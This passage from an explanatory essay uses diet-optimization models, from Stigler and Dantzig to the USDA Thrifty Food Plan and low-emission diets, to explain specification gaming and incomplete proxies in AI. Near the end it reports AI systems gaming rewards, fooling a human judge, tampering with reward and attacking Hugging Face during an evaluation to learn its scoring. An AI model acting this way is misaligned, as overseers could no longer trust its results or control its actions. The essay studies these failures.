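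| Food | Lowest cost | Least distance at the lowest feasible cost | Least distance at the cost of the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans, peas and lentils | 1,611 g | 1,648 g | 1,190 g |
| Grains, not counting bread and cereal | 1,082 g | 1,083 g | 432 g |
| Fruit juice | 960 g | 960 g | 704 g |
| Other vegetables, not fried | none | none | 654 g |
| Fried potatoes and chips | none | none | 126 g |
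| Soft drinks | none | none | 376 g |
| Total cost | about $19.30 | about $19.30 | $27.60 |

At the lowest feasible cost, the two objectives give almost the same basket, which includes about 400 grams of beans, peas and lentils per person per day. The index counts these foods as both vegetables and protein, so they can meet several targets at once, much as ketchup helped Locks's diet meet its vegetable minimum.

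With another $8.30 a day, the distance objective brings back carrots, greens and potatoes, but also chips, fried potatoes and about a can of soft drink a day for the family. The family still gets 480 grams of coffee and tea, but the program switches to the less nutritious, more expensive kind. All these baskets score 100, so the extra money only buys more familiar foods, including some that nutritionists would rather people gave up.

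Bardin and colleagues also measured the effect of the practicality limits alone. Without them, the cheapest basket with a perfect score and enough calories costs about $17.55 a day, so the limits add roughly $1.75, or 10 percent. The basket without limits contains 128 grams of sugar, a cheap source of calories that the limits remove. It has no coffee or tea, while each basket with the limits has exactly 480 grams of coffee or tea, which looks like a minimum.

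When they removed the calorie requirement as well, the cheapest "perfect" diet contained almost no food, and every amount and the total cost rounded to zero. The index scores foods mostly in relation to the calories they supply, so a tiny amount of food with the right proportions scores as well as a full day's meals. Smith's low-calorie diet, by contrast, had a protein minimum.

### Criticism of the 2021 plan and the search for alternatives

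The 21 percent increase drew attention to a model few people had examined. The National Agricultural Law Center's *USDA Updates the Thrifty Food Plan* reports that members of Congress asked GAO to look into USDA's methods and legal authority for the change. GAO recommended, among other things, that USDA examine other feasible ways of calculating the plan.

USDA's *Alternative Approaches for Evaluating the TFP Report Summary* defended the agency's approach on the grounds that it had kept the underlying model from earlier revisions, changed it only on clear and convincing evidence, and had experts from other USDA agencies review the methods. Reviewers from the same department are not very independent. USDA's *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021* makes the code and data available, which is a better defense because outsiders can change a constraint and recalculate the cost, as they could with Foytik's printed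 requirements.

USDA also commissioned the study by Bardin and colleagues to test the alternatives that an expert panel had proposed.

The panel's preferred option was to base the plan on the purchases of families who already buy a healthy diet, because these would automatically reflect taste, convenience and waste. Bardin and colleagues had two sources of data, including a national survey with a full week of purchases for each of 4,826 households. In both sources, too few households had the right members and also bought food close enough to the guidelines, so the researchers could not calculate a reliable cost.

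Another proposal was to have nutritionists write healthy, inexpensive menus. These averaged $44.73 a day, 62 percent more than the official plan, and none met the official cost. Palatability accounts for only part of the difference, because the nutritionists did not have a price for every item as they worked. They would probably have written cheaper menus if they had.

The third proposal put preferences into the objective, as Balintfy had done with dishes. Bardin and colleagues estimated preferences from surveys of what people eat, then maximized satisfaction subject to cost and nutrition constraints. The resulting basket cost $27.66, six cents more than the official plan, and was not meaningfully different. Another version, designed to find the most efficient way to produce a healthy diet, gave no usable result.

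The two answers, $27.66 and $27.60, may be so close because distance is a good substitute for preference. Given what Zhao and colleagues found, it is at least as likely that the same constraints determined both.

Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in 2025, before the study was finished. The law allows the next revision no earlier than October 1, 2027, and forbids it from raising the plan's cost beyond inflation. Until then, USDA adjusts the cost for food prices every month. USDA has also commissioned research on food waste and on how to measure the convenience and variety of the plan's foods.

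Under the law, USDA will have to start from a fixed budget next time, whereas in 2021 it looked for a budget that would satisfy its nutrition rules and practicality limits. If new dietary advice is stricter, or if the plan's foods have become more expensive relative to others, there may be no feasible basket. USDA would then have to loosen a nutrition rule or a practicality limit, as it did with sodium in 2006.

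### Diets with lower emissions

Environmental researchers got the same absurd answers when they minimized greenhouse gas emissions. Macdiarmid, Kyle and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainable diets for the future*, linked the nutrients in 82 food groups to the emissions from producing those foods, and used linear programming to look for a low-emission diet that met an adult's nutritional needs.

With only nutritional constraints, the diet contained seven foods, all in unrealistic quantities, and cut emissions by 90 percent compared with 1990. Macdiarmid and colleagues then added acceptability constraints to include foods that people in Britain commonly eat, in sensible amounts. The new diet had 52 foods and cut emissions by 36 percent. It still included meat, though less than people were eating, and cost about as much as the average British household spent on food. The researchers also wrote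 a seven-day menu to check that the foods could make real meals.

Emissions from the acceptable diet are more than six times those from the seven-food diet, at 64 percent of the 1990 level instead of 10 percent. This resembles a Stigler gap measured in greenhouse gases, and it too depends on the modellers' idea of a sensible amount. Nobody was going to eat the seven foods, so the difference of 54 percentage points was never an achievable reduction.

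Macdiarmid and colleagues minimized emissions and used limits to keep the diet acceptable. In *How low can dietary greenhouse gas emissions be reduced*, Perignon, Masset and colleagues (2016) instead minimized departure from the observed diet while tightening a limit on emissions step by step, using 402 foods commonly eaten in France. They did this with no nutritional requirements, with requirements for macronutrients such as protein and fat, and with a full set of requirements. The results show how much the diet has to change for each further cut in emissions, so readers can decide how large a cut to aim for.

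The answer also depends on which changes the model allows. *Within-food-group optimization improves nutritional adequacy, sustainability, and acceptability of modeled diets* (2025) looks for the smallest dietary change that cuts emissions by at least 30 percent. One version of the model can change only the total amount of each food group, so someone who eats less beef must also eat less of every other food in that group. The other version can also change the mix within a group. This can never make the smallest necessary change larger and will often make it smaller, because replacing beef with chicken may cut emissions considerably without changing the total amount of meat. A model that adjusts only group totals can therefore make a low-emission diet look harder to accept than it is.

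*Reducing disease burden through sustainable diets* (2026) instead combines the goals in one objective, a weighted sum of deviation from food habits, environmental impact and the burden of disease. Someone has to choose the three weights, which sum to 1, but they make the trade-off visible. Raising the weight on habits gives a more familiar diet that is usually worse for health or the environment.

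These choices can affect official advice. *The planet on our plates* (2024) reports that the Netherlands, France and Germany have used linear programming with environmental constraints for their national dietary guidelines. Yet Baungaard and colleagues found that researchers had assessed how acceptability limits or objectives changed the result for only a quarter of the models reviewed. Based on the 18 studies that allowed some comparison, the reviewers concluded that diets modelled for acceptability usually contained more plants and less beef than current diets and were at least as nutritious. But most of those models also had nutritional or environmental goals, so acceptability may not have caused the improvement.

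### Habit as a standard

Closeness to the present diet is an imperfect proxy for acceptability. The formula penalizes an increase in a food as much as an equal decrease, so it penalizes extra pears even for someone who would love to eat more of them. Diet surveys also reflect what people can afford and what local shops sell, not only what they like.

Bad habits, such as the soft drinks in the USDA experiment, stay in the plan unless a constraint removes them. A 2025 French study, *To be climate-friendly, food-based dietary guidelines must include limits on total meat*, ran into the same problem. It minimized the squared change in 47 food groups, dividing each change by the standard deviation of people's intake so that foods whose consumption varies widely could change more easily. It first found the closest diet that met the nutritional and official food guidelines, with no limit on emissions.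 If the guidelines don't limit total meat, the optimizer can keep the meat people already eat.

Upper bounds taken from surveys can exclude good foods. Modellers often cap a food at its 95th percentile, the amount that 95 percent of people do not exceed. If only 4 percent of people eat lentils during the survey, that amount is zero, and no diet in the model can contain lentils. *Reducing disease burden through sustainable diets* avoids this for its most detailed food groups by calculating the percentile only among people who eat the food. The cap then permits a normal helping of lentils, although the distance objective still discourages adding them to the diets of people who don't eat them.

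Baungaard and colleagues found that modellers commonly treat foods missing from the recorded diet as unacceptable, even if people might eat them. The surveys were on average eight years old when the models were published, which makes this assumption worse for foods that are becoming popular. One model from New Zealand also limited diets to foods that require little cooking skill, so it excluded flour, lentils and dried peas. That would be sensible for people who can't cook, but it would make the diet needlessly expensive for everyone else.

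An average diet, like an average of Balintfy's preference curves, may not fit any particular person. Seven of the 49 models used individuals' diets instead, and one combined the two. Using individual diets handles differences between people better, but it still treats what each person eats now as the standard.

None of these distances can show that people will accept a diet. Only three of the 49 studies assessed acceptability separately, and those used similarity scores or comparisons with current food trends. Baungaard and colleagues point to a few studies outside their sample that went further, including OPTIMAT, which put optimized school meals into practice.

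## What the cases share, and how they compare with learning systems

People noticed most of the absurd diets as soon as they read them. What happened next depended on the repair.

| Case | Goal | Missing or wrong | Who noticed | Change | Next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler, 1945 | Lowest cost | Taste, left out on purpose | Stigler | None | The exact solution, also mostly flour and beans |
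| Dantzig's first menu | Most dry weight | Zero water content for vinegar | The Dantzigs | Ban on vinegar | 200 bouillon cubes |
| Dantzig's second menu | Most dry weight | No limit on salt | George Dantzig, by tasting | Cap of three cubes | Two pounds of bran |
| Dantzig's third menu | Most dry weight | Poor measure of fullness | Anne Dantzig | Cap on bran | Two pounds of molasses |
| Dantzig's fourth menu | Most dry weight | Poor measure of fullness | Anne Dantzig | Her own menus | No further run |
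| Paul Smith, 1961 | Fewest calories | No minimum for calories | Smith | Other food, chosen freely | No further run |
| Packaged dinners | Lowest cost | No limits on packages or salt | Fourer and colleagues | Limits on packages, salt and calories | No solution until they allowed more salt |
| Locks, 1976 | Lowest cost | Variety | Locks | Caps on every food, minimums for food groups | 68 foods at twice the cost |
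| Cattle feed, 1963 | Lowest cost | Variation in protein | Van de Panne and Popp | Enough protein in 95 percent of batches | A mix costing 3.3 percent more |
| Low-emission diet, 2012 | Lowest emissions | Acceptability | Macdiarmid and colleagues | Common foods in sensible amounts | 52 foods instead of seven |

Banning or capping one food mostly led to too much of another. Locks and Macdiarmid's group limited many foods at once, so no single food could dominate the diet. Their diets became recognizable but cost more or caused more emissions.

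Only testing each batch for protein would have revealed that the cattle feed was weak. Barley and sesame are normal ingredients, so reading the answer would not have exposed the problem. The most absurd answers, such as drinking 500 gallons of vinegar, may therefore be the least dangerous, because nobody would follow them.

### Which faults count as specification gaming

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and other AI researchers at DeepMind use the title phrase for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down.

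Stigler's diet does not fit the definition of specification gaming, because he wanted only the cost of nutrition and left out taste deliberately. The same diet would have fitted the definition if the Army had served it to soldiers, so whether an answer counts as specification gaming depends on what it is used for.

The bouillon cubes came from a forgotten constraint. The nutritional requirements did not limit salt, much as the reward for the Lego block did not specify which way up the block should be. Bran and molasses also fit the comparison, but the fault there was in the objective. Both scored well on dry weight, the proxy for fullness, but neither menu would have left Dantzig comfortably full. The USDA experiment that found a "perfect" diet with almost no food is another proxy failure, since the index measured the proportions of a diet and not its size.

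Vinegar entered the diet through a data error. Krakovna and colleagues count similar cases as specification gaming, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. By that standard the vinegar counts too, although correcting one number would have removed it.

Uncertain data are the least clear case. The cheapest feed met its protein requirement on average but left half the batches short, so it fits the definition taken literally. But the averages were correct and the ingredients were sensible. The mill had only failed to specify how often a batch was allowed to fall short.

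### Russell's claim about what an objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a general claim about such failures. When a system optimizes n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. The philosopher Neth quotes the passage in *Against Proxy Optimization* as the intuition behind a more formal argument.

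Part of the claim follows from the geometry of linear programs. At a vertex, a problem with nine nutrient constraints has at most nine foods strictly between zero and their caps. If 100 foods had no effect on the objective, at least 91 of them would therefore be at zero or at a cap. The same limit applies to foods that do affect the objective, so linearity makes the amounts extreme whether or not the objective includes them. For example, all 77 of Stigler's foods had a price, and the optimal diet still left out 72 of them.

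Russell's claim is more informative about quantities such as salt and taste, which depend on the foods but have no variables of their own. Dantzig's bouillon cubes contained a dangerous amount of salt. But Bassi's flour diet supplied only slightly more vitamin B6 than the allowance, though that requirement didn't affect the answer. Russell was right to say "often", because a neglected quantity becomes extreme only if the foods that score best happen to contain a great deal of it or very little.

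The kind of objective matters too. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is likely to hold when maximizing or minimizing pushes some variables to unusual values, but is less obvious when those variables only need to reach plausible ones. For example, a food plan that stays close to what people usually eat has roughly the usual amount of salt, even if the program has no data on salt. This protection disappears when a tight budget forces the diet far from the usual one.

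### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the idea into a mathematical model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of their values, s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L). The person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as

C(s) ≤ 0,

where C also rises with every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of the available room. Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.

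The person cannot describe all L attributes to the machine, so the machine maximizes a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L) and rises with each of those J. U, C and the proxy are all continuous.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the state could not have been final.

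The main theorem gives the condition under which reaching the floor is a disaster. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any attribute missing from it and any u, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that full optimization brings utility down to u or below. This guarantee does not hold if the condition fails.

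Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and C always rises faster than some minimum rate.

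Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

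Suppose revenue and engagement start at 4, diversity and well-being start at 5, and none can go below zero. The total is 18, and the squares add up to 82, below the limit of 100. If the system first raises revenue and engagement without lowering the other two, both reach 5 and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. After that, revenue and engagement can rise only if diversity and well-being fall. The system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, rises throughout, from 8 to 10 to 14.1.

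If all four start at 3 instead, the total is 12, and the same final state is an improvement. The theorem shows that optimizing the proxy would be harmful if the floors were low enough, but the actual floors may be too high for that. Neth makes this objection with a similar example, and also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

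Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Combined with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and it does not require utility to be unlimited.

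### How well diets fit the theorem

Stigler's problem allows a simple test of the first theorem. If the proxy is money saved, the missing attributes are the nine nutrients, and the floors are their requirements, the theorem predicts that all nine nutrients will be exactly at their minimums. In the optimal diet, only five are, and iron is at about five times its minimum.

The prediction fails because C does not rise with every attribute. Iron has a shadow price of zero in this diet because the beans supply it whether or not it is required, so giving up a little iron would save no money. Taste doesn't fall to its lowest possible level either. Flour and beans are dull, but a worse-tasting diet could easily cost more.

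Dantzig's menus break other assumptions of the model. It assumes that people want more of every attribute in the proxy, but Dantzig wanted to feel full and did not care about dry weight for its own sake. Neth calls this a correlated proxy and notes that the first theorem still covers it, because that theorem only requires the proxy to rise with its attributes. The main theorem as stated does not cover it. The model also assumes accurate data, which excludes the vinegar case, and no uncertainty, which excludes the variable cattle feed.

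The bouillon case is a closer match. Dantzig wanted little salt, but the objective left salt out, and accepting more salt allowed more dry weight within the same calories. The calorie limit also limited how bad the answer could be, because it restricted the number of cubes, but the answer was still dangerous.

Diets that trade variety against cost or emissions probably come closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Locks's rules for variety more than doubled the cost of the diet. Even there, the cheapest diet had 20 foods instead of one. None of the diets meets every assumption, so the theorem explains why the answers tend to be worst in whatever the objective leaves out, but it does not prove that any of them had to be bad.

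Actual Balance has a plausible counterpart in ordinary life, since most people who can afford their present food would rather keep it than live on the cheapest adequate diet. But the condition still relies on the first theorem, so surplus iron is a problem for it too.

### Keeping things fixed, or changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within their model. One is to hold every attribute that the proxy omits at its present value. If the proxy measures utility with those attributes fixed, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A rough version of this is to design food plans that change the amounts in current diets as little as possible, in the hope that taste and convenience will stay about the same. Holding all those attributes fixed is much harder when nobody has a full list of what matters.

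The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. Utility then rises if each proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, the machine doesn't waste resources, and the state changes only a little between revisions. If the machine can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

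This remedy did not work for Dantzig, even though he revised his model every day, because a linear program goes straight to the optimum instead of taking small steps. Each time he added a cap, the new optimum was as extreme as the old one. Balintfy's dieticians were in a better position because they could change one dish and see a revised menu before accepting it.

Neth doubts that the second remedy is practical. Choosing the right proxy at each step requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things are getting worse and looking for a better proxy, which is roughly what Anne Dantzig did after the molasses. This rule doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it only requires someone to recognize that things are getting worse.

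### What learning systems have in common with linear programs

Conversable Economist takes Dantzig's story as a lesson for AI that a computer will solve the problem as it was stated. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He notes that operations researchers, control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

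In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game. It was also rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. As with the bouillon cubes, the optimizer exploited something the specification had not ruled out.

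Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. Because it is hard to write a formula for a task such as grasping a ball, researchers have trained systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it looked to the judge as if it had grasped the ball. The error now came from the judge's limited view rather than from a written formula.

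A linear program is explicit, so anyone can read its constraints, find the figure for vinegar and use shadow prices to see which requirements affect the result. The reward in the boat race was also a readable rule, but a trained neural network stores the behaviour it has learned in a large mass of numbers, with no readable instruction to go in circles.

A linear program also reaches its best score on the first run, so a serious fault tends to show at once. Learning systems improve gradually, so a faulty reward can seem adequate for a long time and fail only when the system becomes more capable. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification when a weaker algorithm would not. Dantzig's experience offers little guidance about faults that appear this late.

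A linear program also cannot affect its own scoring. The water content on the punched card stayed the same however much vinegar the solution contained. An AI system that acts in the world may be able to change how its reward is calculated or influence the people who judge it, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation, their most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how the scoring worked.

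Dantzig's computer produced a list, which he read over the phone before anyone cooked, while an agent may take many actions before a person looks at any of them. Reading a plan first is a safeguard, but only against faults a reader can see. It would not catch weak cattle feed, which looks the same as good feed.

### Language models that write the constraints

People now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to set up optimization problems. The user describes a problem in words, the language model writes the variables, objective and constraints as a computer program, and an ordinary solver finds the answer. This brings back the oldest difficulty in the diet problem, because a program with a missing constraint usually still runs.

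Researchers test this with collections of written problems that have known solutions. The simplest test compares the final answers, but that does not reveal what went wrong. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes comparing the constraints directly. Precision is the share of the language model's constraints that belong in the problem, and recall is

constraints correctly written / all constraints in the reference solution.

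Low recall means that constraints are missing. If the reference has ten constraints and the language model writes nine of them and nothing else, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 90 percent. The one missing constraint can still make the answer absurd, as when Dantzig's program prescribed 200 bouillon cubes because it had no limit on them.

*OPT-Engine* (2026) tested language models on altered versions of standard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Complicating the wording or changing the objective hardly reduced the models' accuracy, but adding even simple constraints reduced it substantially. The paper suggests that the models rely on familiar textbook versions of the problems. This is a concern for practical use, since real problems usually have unusual extra constraints.

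Other studies classify the errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) counts the errors that involve missing constraints in two collections, the short word problems of NL4Opt and the harder linear programs of Mamo ComplexLP. *SemOPT* (2026) examines 40 problems that its system still got wrong after trying to correct its mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests language models on writing efficient programs for large problems and labels the faults in the results.

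| Study | What the figure counts | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Opt-Verifier*, NL4Opt | Missing constraints | 37.3% |
| *Opt-Verifier*, Mamo ComplexLP | Missing constraints | 20.0% |
| *SemOPT* | Faults in constraints | 37.5% (15 of 40) |
| *FrontierOR*, Claude Opus 4.6 | Faults in constraints | 39.1% |
| *FrontierOR*, three other language models | Faults in constraints | 34.8–45.7% |

These are shares of errors, so they do not measure how often a language model leaves out a constraint, and a system that makes very few mistakes could still have a high share. The *Opt-Verifier* figures count only missing constraints, while the others also include constraints that are present but wrong. The pattern also varies between language models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the largest category in *FrontierOR* was programming faults, at 34.6 and 32.0 percent.

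Many faulty programs run without producing a warning. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 91.1 percent of the programs written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5 percent were correct formulations. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1 and 22.6 percent. *NLData2Opt* (2026), which supplies data along with the written description, also reports that programs ran more often than they gave the right optimum.

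Constraints that a description only implies are the hardest to recover. *SemOPT* gives this as the reason constraints caused more of the remaining errors than any other part of the mathematics. *OptArgus* (2026) has a separate category for missing implicit constraints, which includes ordinary business rules that nobody thought to mention. The limit on salt that Dantzig's doctor took for granted was a similar kind of rule.

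Such tests can count a constraint as missing only if it is in the reference solution, which means someone must already have thought of it. If the reference were Dantzig's own first model, a language model could reproduce every constraint, score 100 percent for recall, and still recommend the bouillon.
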